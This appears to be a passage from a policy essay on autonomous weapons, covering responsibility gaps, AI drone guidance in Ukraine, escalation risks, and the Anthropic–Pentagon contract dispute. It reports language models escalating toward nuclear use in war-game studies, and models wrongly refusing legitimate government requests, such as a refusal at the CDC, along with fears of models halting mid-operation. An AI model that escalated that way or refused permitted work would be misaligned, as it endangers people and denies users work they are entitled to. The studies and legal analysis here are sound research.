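Oimann argues that critics of the responsibility gap often answer a different question from the one Matthias and Sparrow ask, which is whether the people who use a weapon are responsible for a particular death. An engineer's responsibility for poor training data doesn't settle this, just as a rifle maker's duty to build a safe rifle doesn't replace the soldier's duty to aim it properly. But design and use are harder to separate in weapons trained on data, because developers make some of the targeting decisions.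 In the ambulance case, the people who labelled the training pictures helped decide what would count as a military lorry, perhaps years before the war.

Some deaths may be accidents for which nobody is at fault. Oimann describes how Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare weapons to bridges. Engineers agree how reliable a bridge must be. If it falls in conditions it should have withstood, someone is at fault, but if a once-in-a-century storm brings it down, perhaps nobody is. A weapon could have a similar tolerance level, and an error within it would be an accident. But the people who accept the risk of a cheaper bridge usually get to cross it, whereas the ambulance crew had no say in the drone's tolerance level and gained nothing from it.

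### Many people who owe an answer

Maximilian Kiener thinks AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything that duty required. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous to shrug and drive on. He owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

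Many of the people who build, test, regulate and use a machine may owe answers of this kind. In the ambulance case, the families could question the engineers who chose the pictures, the officials who bought the drone and the commander who launched it. This would meet part of Sparrow's demand that relatives learn why someone died. For Kiener, answering for a harm is different from giving a technical account of it, so nobody needs to explain the model's weights. The commander can say why the drone was over that road and what checks were done beforehand.

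But the families may want someone punished as well as an explanation, and Kiener's kind of responsibility does not by itself justify punishment. It is also easier for each person to blame someone else when there are many people to question. The engineers can say they built what the army ordered, the buyers can say the test results were good, and the commander can say the buyers had approved the drone.

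Naming one person in advance could prevent a gap in responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone of sufficiently high standing accept a "blank check" of responsibility for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that blaming an officer would be unfair, because the officer would have agreed to take the blame. The officer would also have a strong reason to ask for the test results before signing. But agreeing to take the blame is not the same as being at fault, and a court that requires intent could not convict the officer on the agreement alone.

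### Lost control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the idea of a responsibility gap, where blame is fitting but impossible, contradicts itself. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. This objection may not weaken Sparrow's position much, since he can drop the word "gap" and say that it is wrong to fight with weapons that kill without anyone being answerable.

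They also think it is a mistake to assume that someone must be to blame for a machine's act just because a human would be to blame for the same act. In their view, a machine is more like a young child, whom nobody blames. Sparrow used child soldiers to argue for the opposite conclusion, but the two comparisons are compatible, because people blame a child soldier's killing on whoever gave the child a rifle, not on the child.

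Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the real problem is a control gap. In their view, a machine that can't understand moral reasons should still act as though it could, well enough to keep the risk to others acceptable. If it doesn't, there is a control gap, and the people who make and regulate the machine have a duty to close it. The ambulance drone had a control gap because it could not recognise a vehicle it had to spare. Its makers could add local ambulances to the training pictures, or the army could ban the drone from roads near hospitals or have a person check each target.

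This approach has the advantage of calling for repairs to the drone before anyone dies, whereas a theory of blame is mostly useful afterwards. But it depends on the acceptable level of risk, which the two philosophers allow to vary with the kind of agent and the circumstances, and which they suggest may be lower for machines than for people. Somebody still has to set that level for a drone flying over a road that ambulances use, and the higher it is, the easier it becomes to attribute a death to bad luck.

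*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing responsibility gaps into two kinds, one concerning knowledge, as when investigators can't discover who is at fault, and one concerning misaligned control. Better records would help with the first kind but would not make a drone better at recognising an ambulance.

### What people knew before the launch

Whether there is a gap in the ambulance case depends on facts about people as well as about the drone.

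| What happened before the launch | Who is most plausibly at fault | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The maker warned that nobody had tested the model on the region's vehicles, and the commander launched the drone anyway | The commander, for recklessness | Small |
| The maker knew this and hid it | The maker | Small |
| Nobody asked where the training pictures came from | The maker and the officials who bought the drone, for negligence | Moderate, since negligence alone is rarely a war crime |
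| The army tested the drone widely on local vehicles, including ambulances, and it passed | Perhaps nobody | Large |

Using a weapon known to be unreliable looks reckless, at least where it could hit civilians. Using the same weapon over empty desert might not be reckless, because the risk could be small enough to justify. Responsibility is hardest to assign when a weapon works well but is poorly understood. Its users have reason to trust it because it has passed every sensible test, and then it fails in a way nobody can explain.

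Someone has to decide to leave a weapon's learning switched on in the field. If that person knew that each update might undo the test results, the decision is open to the same criticism as fielding an untested weapon. A person may therefore be to blame even when a weapon keeps learning, the case that seems to create the largest gap in responsibility, as Matthias argued.

The responsibility gap adds little to the case for waiting until the technology matures. The danger of an immature weapon is already a reason to wait, and if an army uses one anyway, there is usually someone to blame. The gap grows as weapons become reliable enough to satisfy people who wanted to wait, so it better supports a permanent ban. Yet a reliable weapon would also cause fewer wrongful deaths, and human armies already cause some for which nobody is held to account. Sparrow's own condition rules out only weapons whose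 nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible, not every weapon that might cause a blameless accident. When such accidents are rare, compensation from the state and an honest explanation may be enough, though not for someone who believes a person must answer for each death.

The table also shows that commanders have an incentive not to read the maker's warning, since one who reads it and launches the drone is in more legal danger than one who never opens the file. States discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva have agreed that accountability can't pass to machines, but that principle leaves open which person should have read the warning. An army could require the commander to sign, before each launch, a short list of the places, vehicles and weather that testers had covered with that version of the model. A commander who then sent the drone outside those limits could not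 plead ignorance. If the drone killed an ambulance crew within those limits, investigators would know to start with the testers.

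## Whether restraint is safer when opponents do not wait

An army that tests every version of a model and checks every target will usually field its weapons later than an army that does neither. If the two go to war, the careful army may lose, and its civilians may then live under a government that took less care. This is the strongest objection to waiting. It assumes that learning systems are useful enough to decide a war against an opponent who lacks them, but not that they are safe.

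*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns, "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." It argues that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States can't keep pace by deliberating. But it recommends that American forces start by experimenting in their own training and exercises. Most people who want to wait could accept that, because the weapons wouldn't be used to kill anyone there.

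The objection is stronger for a country that is already under attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, said Ukraine must field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

### Learned guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use huge numbers of small drones that carry explosives. The pilot steers by radio, watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer blocks the radio link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Russian jammers typically protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so the pilot loses control of the drone just before it arrives. Even without jamming, the signal can lag by two or three seconds, during which a lorry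 moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres.

Learned guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot flies towards the target, marks it on the screen and flips a switch. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. One Ukrainian company sells a module that does this for $50 to $100. Early software from another, NORDA Dynamics, worked from 400 metres away. By summer 2025 its range had reached 2,000 metres, so the pilot can lock on from well outside the jammed circle.

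The New York Times describes an attack on a warehouse where Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, made by a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It lost its link during the dive but still hit the building, though nobody knew whether it had harmed any soldiers.

The published hit rates come mostly from people who use, buy or sell these drones. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. In 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters another set of figures, which The Christian Science Monitor carried. The Bumblebee figure comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026).

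| Who supplied the figures | Pilot alone | With learned guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and manufacturers, to CSIS | 10–20%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% |
| Ukrainian official, to Reuters | 30–50% in most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction |
| Bumblebee sales pamphlet | Not given | Over 70% |

CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Its own ranges imply a factor of between 3.5 (a rise from 20 to 70 per cent) and 8 (a rise from 10 to 80 per cent), but less than 3 for a highly skilled pilot. An army needs about eight drones for each hit at a hit rate of 12 per cent, and one or two at 75 per cent. These numbers match what CSIS heard from Ukrainian forces.

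Not everyone at the front found such a large improvement. A Euromaidan Press summary of a *Forbes* article quotes a Ukrainian drone commander whose own tests were "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background. He thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could also hit 80 per cent of the time.

It is also unclear which flights the developers count. If 40 of every 100 drones crash before the pilot can lock on, and 80 per cent of the rest hit, the army gets 48 hits from 100 launches. Hit rates based on all launches can be very different. Safronov (2026), in *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets*, reports that a Russian unit on one sector of the front launched about 100 Lancet drones and hit three targets. Some Lancets have a lock-on function, but the result is hard to compare with the others without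 knowing how many used it.

All these figures measure whether a drone reaches the object it was sent to hit, not whether software can tell a military lorry from an ambulance, because the pilot has usually done that already. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence for learned steering, but much weaker evidence for letting software choose targets.

### What the pilot still decides

Ukraine says a human must decide on every strike, Pavlov and Hunder reported in a November 2025 Reuters article on these drones. But once a drone loses its link to the pilot, the pilot can't cancel the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 72 seconds to fly 2,000 metres, and a bus could pull up beside the target in that time.

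The software may also adjust the pilot's choice. One pilot told Reuters that his system had been trained on vehicles such as cars and motorcycles, and would correct its aim if he marked a point slightly off the car he wanted. That helps on an empty road, but if two cars are close together, the software could select the wrong one.

The New York Times reported that certain weapons could already identify targets at the end of a flight without a person's help, and that one Ukrainian company had trained software to find and hit a stationary object such as an oil tank. It also reported that no known drone automated every step, and that drones under full human control were still far more common. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that in June 2026 pilots were still flying the drones by hand until the last stretch.

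Russia's progress towards autonomous weapons is harder to establish. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Russian drone chose its own target on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian intelligence has reported Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. Yet *Defining Autonomy* states both that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. The argument that a rival isn't waiting depends on which statement is right.

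An army facing jamming also has options other than learned guidance. Both sides fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't disrupt. The pilot keeps control until impact, although the cable limits the drone's range and may snag.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An earlier case shows how hard it is to find out what an opponent's weapon did. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya described a 2020 offensive by Turkish-backed forces allied to the government in Tripoli. Their weapons included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that uses machine learning to classify objects and can also be flown by hand.

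The panel, as quoted in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" attacked retreating fighters and supply convoys. The "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit whom. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which describes how they were set up but doesn't identify any attack they made in that mode.

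Many news stories asked whether this was the first time an autonomous robot had killed a person. But the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that these weapons had killed anyone while unsupervised. The manufacturer denied that the drone had attacked targets autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. It had an obvious interest in denying this, but the panel published no flight records that would settle the matter.

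The panel's account is good evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode was in use in Libya by 2020. It gives no hit rate, so it doesn't show whether the mode worked or gave anyone an advantage. It also suggests that an agreement to keep such modes switched off would be hard to verify, because a drone flown by a person and one attacking on its own may leave the same wreckage.

### Automatic systems that react to each other

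Waiting may be safer even against a rival who doesn't, if the greater danger comes from both sides having automatic systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation considered this the greatest risk of military AI and compared it to the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which it attributed partly to one person trading by hand amid much larger automated trading.

The official report on the crash, which two American regulators published that September, placed more emphasis on the role of an investment fund. The fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Every resale added to the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

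If 1,000 contracts are sold once, the fund's program sells 90 more. If those contracts pass through ten traders, the volume is 10,000 and the program sells 900, even though there are no new buyers. In one 14-second period, the fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Prices plunged as other buyers withdrew. The exchange then stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

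Two armed forces could create a similar loop:

1. A drone from country B flies near the border, and country A's air-defence system switches on its targeting radar.
2. B's drone treats a targeting radar as the start of an attack and jams it.
3. A's system treats jamming as an attack and fires.

Each rule makes sense by itself, and the three steps might take a couple of seconds. If A tests its system only against recordings of how B's drones used to behave, A will never find the loop. Written rules are enough to cause such a loop, as the fund's program showed. Learned systems make loops harder to prevent because engineers can't read their rules, and each side may retrain its system without the other knowing.

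In some ways war is more dangerous than a stock market. EFF notes that markets can generally recover from such failures. After the 2010 flash crash, the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike. An exchange could also pause everyone's trading at once, while no authority can impose a pause on two hostile states.

Other differences make a runaway war less likely than a runaway market. Trading programs have permission to act all day, while a commander can withhold permission to fire. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move into position. Navies have also used automatic defensive guns for decades without starting a war by accident, though EFF argues that spreading AI to many more weapons will raise the odds. We can learn from the crash how such an accident could happen, but not how probable it is.

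An armed force could break the loop by letting its automatic defences shoot at an incoming missile but requiring an officer to order any attack on whoever launched it. This would protect a ship almost as quickly as full automation would, but it would give up some of the speed that makes automation attractive for attack.

### War games played by language models

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they direct a country in a crisis. These experiments concern the advice a headquarters might receive, so they provide little evidence about a drone that recognises tanks. Because they proceed in turns, they also can't test whether events move too fast for people to respond.

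Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same model play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models and three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even when the game began calmly. Nuclear attacks were rare, and were most common with a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

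Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a newer experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of nuclear-armed rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full nuclear war was much less common. No model surrendered or fully gave in, even when losing badly.

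The main criticism is that simulated crises are weak evidence about real command. A model has nothing at stake in a simulation and may treat it as a game to win. Real leaders have advisers, allies and voters, and can take a night to think. The results also depend so heavily on the rules of the game that they can't be used to predict how often the same model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was restrained when there was no fixed end but far more aggressive when there was a known final turn.

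Human players would make a useful comparison, since they may also be reckless in a game. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than a hundred national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. The experiments are therefore a reason to test any model that advises commanders, and to test it under different deadlines, but they are weak evidence about whether two real states with such advisers would go to war.

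### A game between two states

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to field a certain learning weapon or wait. Let *b* be the gain from having the weapon when the rival doesn't, and assume that the rival loses the same amount. Let *h* be the harm an immature weapon does to the side that uses it, for example by hitting its own troops. Let *e* be the extra cost to each side when both field the weapon, mostly from the risk of accidental escalation. If both field it, their advantages cancel out. The results for A are:

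| | B waits | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0 | −*b* |
| **A fields** | *b* − *h* | −*h* − *e* |

A gains by fielding only when *b* is greater than *h* if B waits, or greater than *h* + *e* if B fields. So when *h* is greater than *b*, A should wait whatever B does. It will suffer if B fields, but it would suffer more by fielding too. B faces the same numbers, so it should also wait, even without a treaty.

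This reason weakens as the weapon becomes more reliable. Suppose *b* is 4 and *e* is 2, and engineers gradually reduce *h*:

| Harm to own side (*h*) | A's best choice if B waits | A's best choice if B fields | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Wait (0 against −2) | Wait (−4 against −8) | Both wait |
| 3 | Field (1 against 0) | Wait (−4 against −5) | One fields and the other holds back |
| 1 | Field (3 against 0) | Field (−3 against −4) | Both field |

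When *h* is 3, each state wants to be the one that fields, so each has a reason to rush. When *h* is 1, both field and each gets −3, although each would have got 0 if both had waited. This is the simplest form of the arms-race argument, and game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to wait would help both states, but each would be tempted to break it, especially if cheating were as hard to detect as the Kargu-2's autonomous mode.

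Better engineering might not reduce *e* much, because two accurate systems can still react to each other too fast. It also would not remove the temptation to start small conflicts when few soldiers are at risk, and those conflicts may grow. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker states without such weapons to retaliate through terrorism and assassination. If so, the advantage *b* of being the only side with the weapon is smaller than battlefield results alone would suggest.

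The game counts only harm to the state that makes the decision. A drone that often mistakes foreign farmers for fighters might do its owner very little harm, so *h* would be low and self-interest would favour fielding it. The same applies to the cheap swarms that worried Russell. Self-interest can therefore delay weapons that endanger their users, but it protects everyone else much less.

The benefits and harms of using immature AI may also differ between two rivals. Ukraine could lose its independence if it is defeated, so even a modest improvement in its drones is very valuable. The United States in peacetime gains less from fielding a weapon a year earlier, and its policy already allows it to test and approve autonomous weapons. The benefits and harms also differ between functions. Learned steering brings a large advantage in a jammed area and adds fairly little harm, because the pilot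 chooses the target. Letting the software choose the target may bring only a little more advantage and much more harm.

### Evidence about which game it is

An army could estimate *b* by randomly assigning drones on the same part of the front to fly with or without learned guidance, then counting the hits per launch. It should repeat the trial every few months, since the enemy will adapt, and include fibre-optic drones for comparison. None of the Ukrainian figures comes from a published trial of this kind.

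To estimate *h*, the army would need to know how often the weapon hit its own troops, or attacked the wrong object in a way that hurt the army's cause. Hit rates don't measure this. If a drone locks on to a friendly lorry and destroys it, the hit rate in a sales pamphlet counts that as a hit.

The danger of escalation is the hardest to measure because rivals rarely test their weapons together. An armed force can still run its own system against a simulation of the rival's and measure the time from the first reaction to the first shot. If that takes two seconds and an officer needs thirty to understand the situation, human supervision won't prevent an accident. Records of near misses between real systems would be better evidence, but simulations don't endanger anyone.

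If a state withdrew a learning weapon while its rival kept using one, that would suggest the weapon did its own side more harm than good. Ukraine has instead expanded its use of learned guidance. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a small fraction of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By the end of 2025, NORDA Dynamics alone had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules. This suggests that Ukraine thinks the guidance is worth having, although its buyers may have relied on the same hit rates as everyone else.

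## Who has set limits so far: companies, legislatures and treaty talks

Ukraine's government decided for itself how far to trust learned guidance. Elsewhere, suppliers have tried to make that decision for the armed forces through promises and contracts, American senators through a draft law, and diplomats through talks in Geneva that began in 2014.

### Google's pledge

In June 2018, about a week after telling employees that it would leave Project Maven, Google published principles for its work on AI. Among other applications, the principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

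Google's reasons for the pledge had nothing to do with error rates. The pledge would have covered even a perfectly accurate weapon, and it named no test that, once met, would end the commitment. It was also narrower than it sounds because it depended on a technology's principal purpose. It arguably did not cover software that finds lorries in drone video, even if an officer then used the result to choose a target, and Google alone decided such cases.

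Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law. Google had changed its view of what rivals were doing, but it did not claim that learning systems had become safe enough for weapons. Because it had made the pledge to the public and not to a customer, it could drop the pledge without anyone else's agreement.

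### The two uses Anthropic excluded

Anthropic put its limits into contracts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted both prohibitions when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

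That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei sought the first exclusion because the models were unreliable, and the second mainly on principle. He wrote to Michael in January that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he did not mean to second-guess how the military runs its operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

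Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats conflicted, since compelling the company to supply Claude would make little sense if Claude were too dangerous to use.

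Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with the company. The war with Iran started a day later, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Just Security, a website about national security law, explains that the older law defines the risk as something "an adversary" might do. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person".

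| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that the company should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect, and that the designation went beyond what the law allows. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The government later backed away from the memorandum's claim that Anthropic had a way into its software after delivery, and conceded that Claude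 was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Judge Lin thought the government's behaviour showed that it did not really fear sabotage. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic and told it that "we are very close here". The government was also discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but she struck down the designation, the ban across all federal agencies and the order to contractors.

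The Washington court was considering only the 2018 law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply during a war.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. The Pentagon was therefore unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

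On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The majority noted that the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic even though the company had called for limits since its founding, and had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. In the majority's account, the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

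Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt its use. A company that states its restrictions openly in a contract does not look like a saboteur, so the Pentagon's case fits best under the last phrase. "Manipulate" could describe training a model to refuse certain tasks, but after a list of hostile acts it more naturally means another hostile act. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects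 that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind supported the opposite conclusion.

The two rulings conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It less easily explains an order that would have barred a defence contractor from using Claude to answer customers' emails, which only Judge Lin had to rule on. But the courts did interpret the same negotiations differently, with Judge Lin seeing retaliation and the majority seeing a failed deal.

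The 2018 designation still stands, so the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude on the defence work it covers. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

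### A model that stops in mid-operation

The majority took seriously a danger that Hegseth had raised. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Both sides therefore argued that Claude might be unreliable, Anthropic because the model might fire at the wrong person and the Pentagon because it might refuse to help at all.

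A contract can't cause such a shutdown. If the contract bars the Pentagon from using Claude to fire weapons and an officer does so anyway, the software keeps running. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the scoring can't interrupt the model.

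Training is different, because a trained model can refuse requests. For example, a model might decline to tell an officer planning a town's evacuation how a nerve agent would spread in the wind, because the question resembles a request for help with a chemical weapon. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix.

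Such refusals come from the model's weights, so accepting "all lawful uses" in a contract would not remove them. Other companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so the risk of a wrongful refusal is a reason to test every supplier's model. By the same formula that applies to a weapon's failures, about 3,000 realistic and independent requests without a wrongful refusal would show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The Pentagon could also keep a second model ready.

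The majority's point about the disputed operation is harder to answer. If lawyers disagree about whether a contract covers a mission, commanders may hesitate to use software their plans depend on. Amodei had said that Anthropic never objected to particular operations, but the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" is ambiguous. It could cover a drone that loses its radio link and finishes an attack its pilot began. A list of permitted and excluded weapons would have been less ambiguous.

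At a hearing in July, government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", which limits how well the Pentagon can evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). If the Pentagon can't examine a model well enough to find a hidden restriction, it will also struggle to detect when the model mistakes an ambulance for a lorry. The argument for excluding Anthropic is at least as good a reason to keep such models away from the decision to fire.

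Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Katsas and Rao suggested in May that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, might be enough to justify the label. Every supplier's models are unpredictable, so distrust has to be the main reason for singling out one company.

### What other companies accepted

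Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that none of them had raised these concerns or would hold a veto over it. In January he had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause, so companies that want new business must accept it.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI had banned all military uses until January 2024, when it narrowed the ban to weapons and other harmful uses. OpenAI says the 2026 contract allows all lawful purposes. The contract also provides that the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

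This limit rests on existing rules, and the most important of them, Directive 3000.09, lets officials approve weapons that choose their own targets. OpenAI's term therefore adds little to the Pentagon's own restrictions, with two exceptions. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit just by rewriting the directive. The models also run only in the cloud, not on the small computers aboard drones, although a model in a data centre could still send a drone instructions whenever the radio link works.

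Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity. Anthropic's refusal had much more effect on which company's models the Pentagon uses than on what the Pentagon may do with them. A supplier's limit restrains an army only if the army can't buy something similar elsewhere, or if most suppliers insist on the same limit.

### Whether a supplier should set limits

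The Pentagon's supporters argue that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The appeals court majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute who had filed a brief for the Pentagon, criticised Judge Lin's decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". His objection applies whether or not Anthropic's limits were wise, because a company that can exclude autonomous weapons today might later exclude a particular war or ally.

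Anthropic's supporters answer that sellers may decide what they sell, and that Anthropic knew its product's faults better than the buyer did. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company, as did 149 former judges and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary. They can't all be dismissed as people who want to restrict the military.

The two camps agree on some points. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Judge Lin accepts that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. According to an early analysis in Lawfare, some concerns about the reliability of Claude's vendor were real, but the designation went beyond the law. Much of the argument is about the penalty, and the rest is about companies that sell a product but forbid some uses of it.

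Makers of military equipment also state limits on its use. A helicopter's manual, for example, gives a maximum load. An army may exceed it in an emergency, but it then accepts the risk and can't blame the maker if the helicopter crashes. A limit based on an AI model's unreliability could work the same way. The supplier would publish where its model fails and decline responsibility for uses outside the tested range. An officer who went ahead despite the written warning would be much more clearly responsible for the result. The elected government would still make the final decision.

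That arrangement would not satisfy a supplier who thinks it wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill, and who would not want to sell such a machine even with a warning. That supplier can only refuse the business or persuade legislators to forbid the use for everyone.

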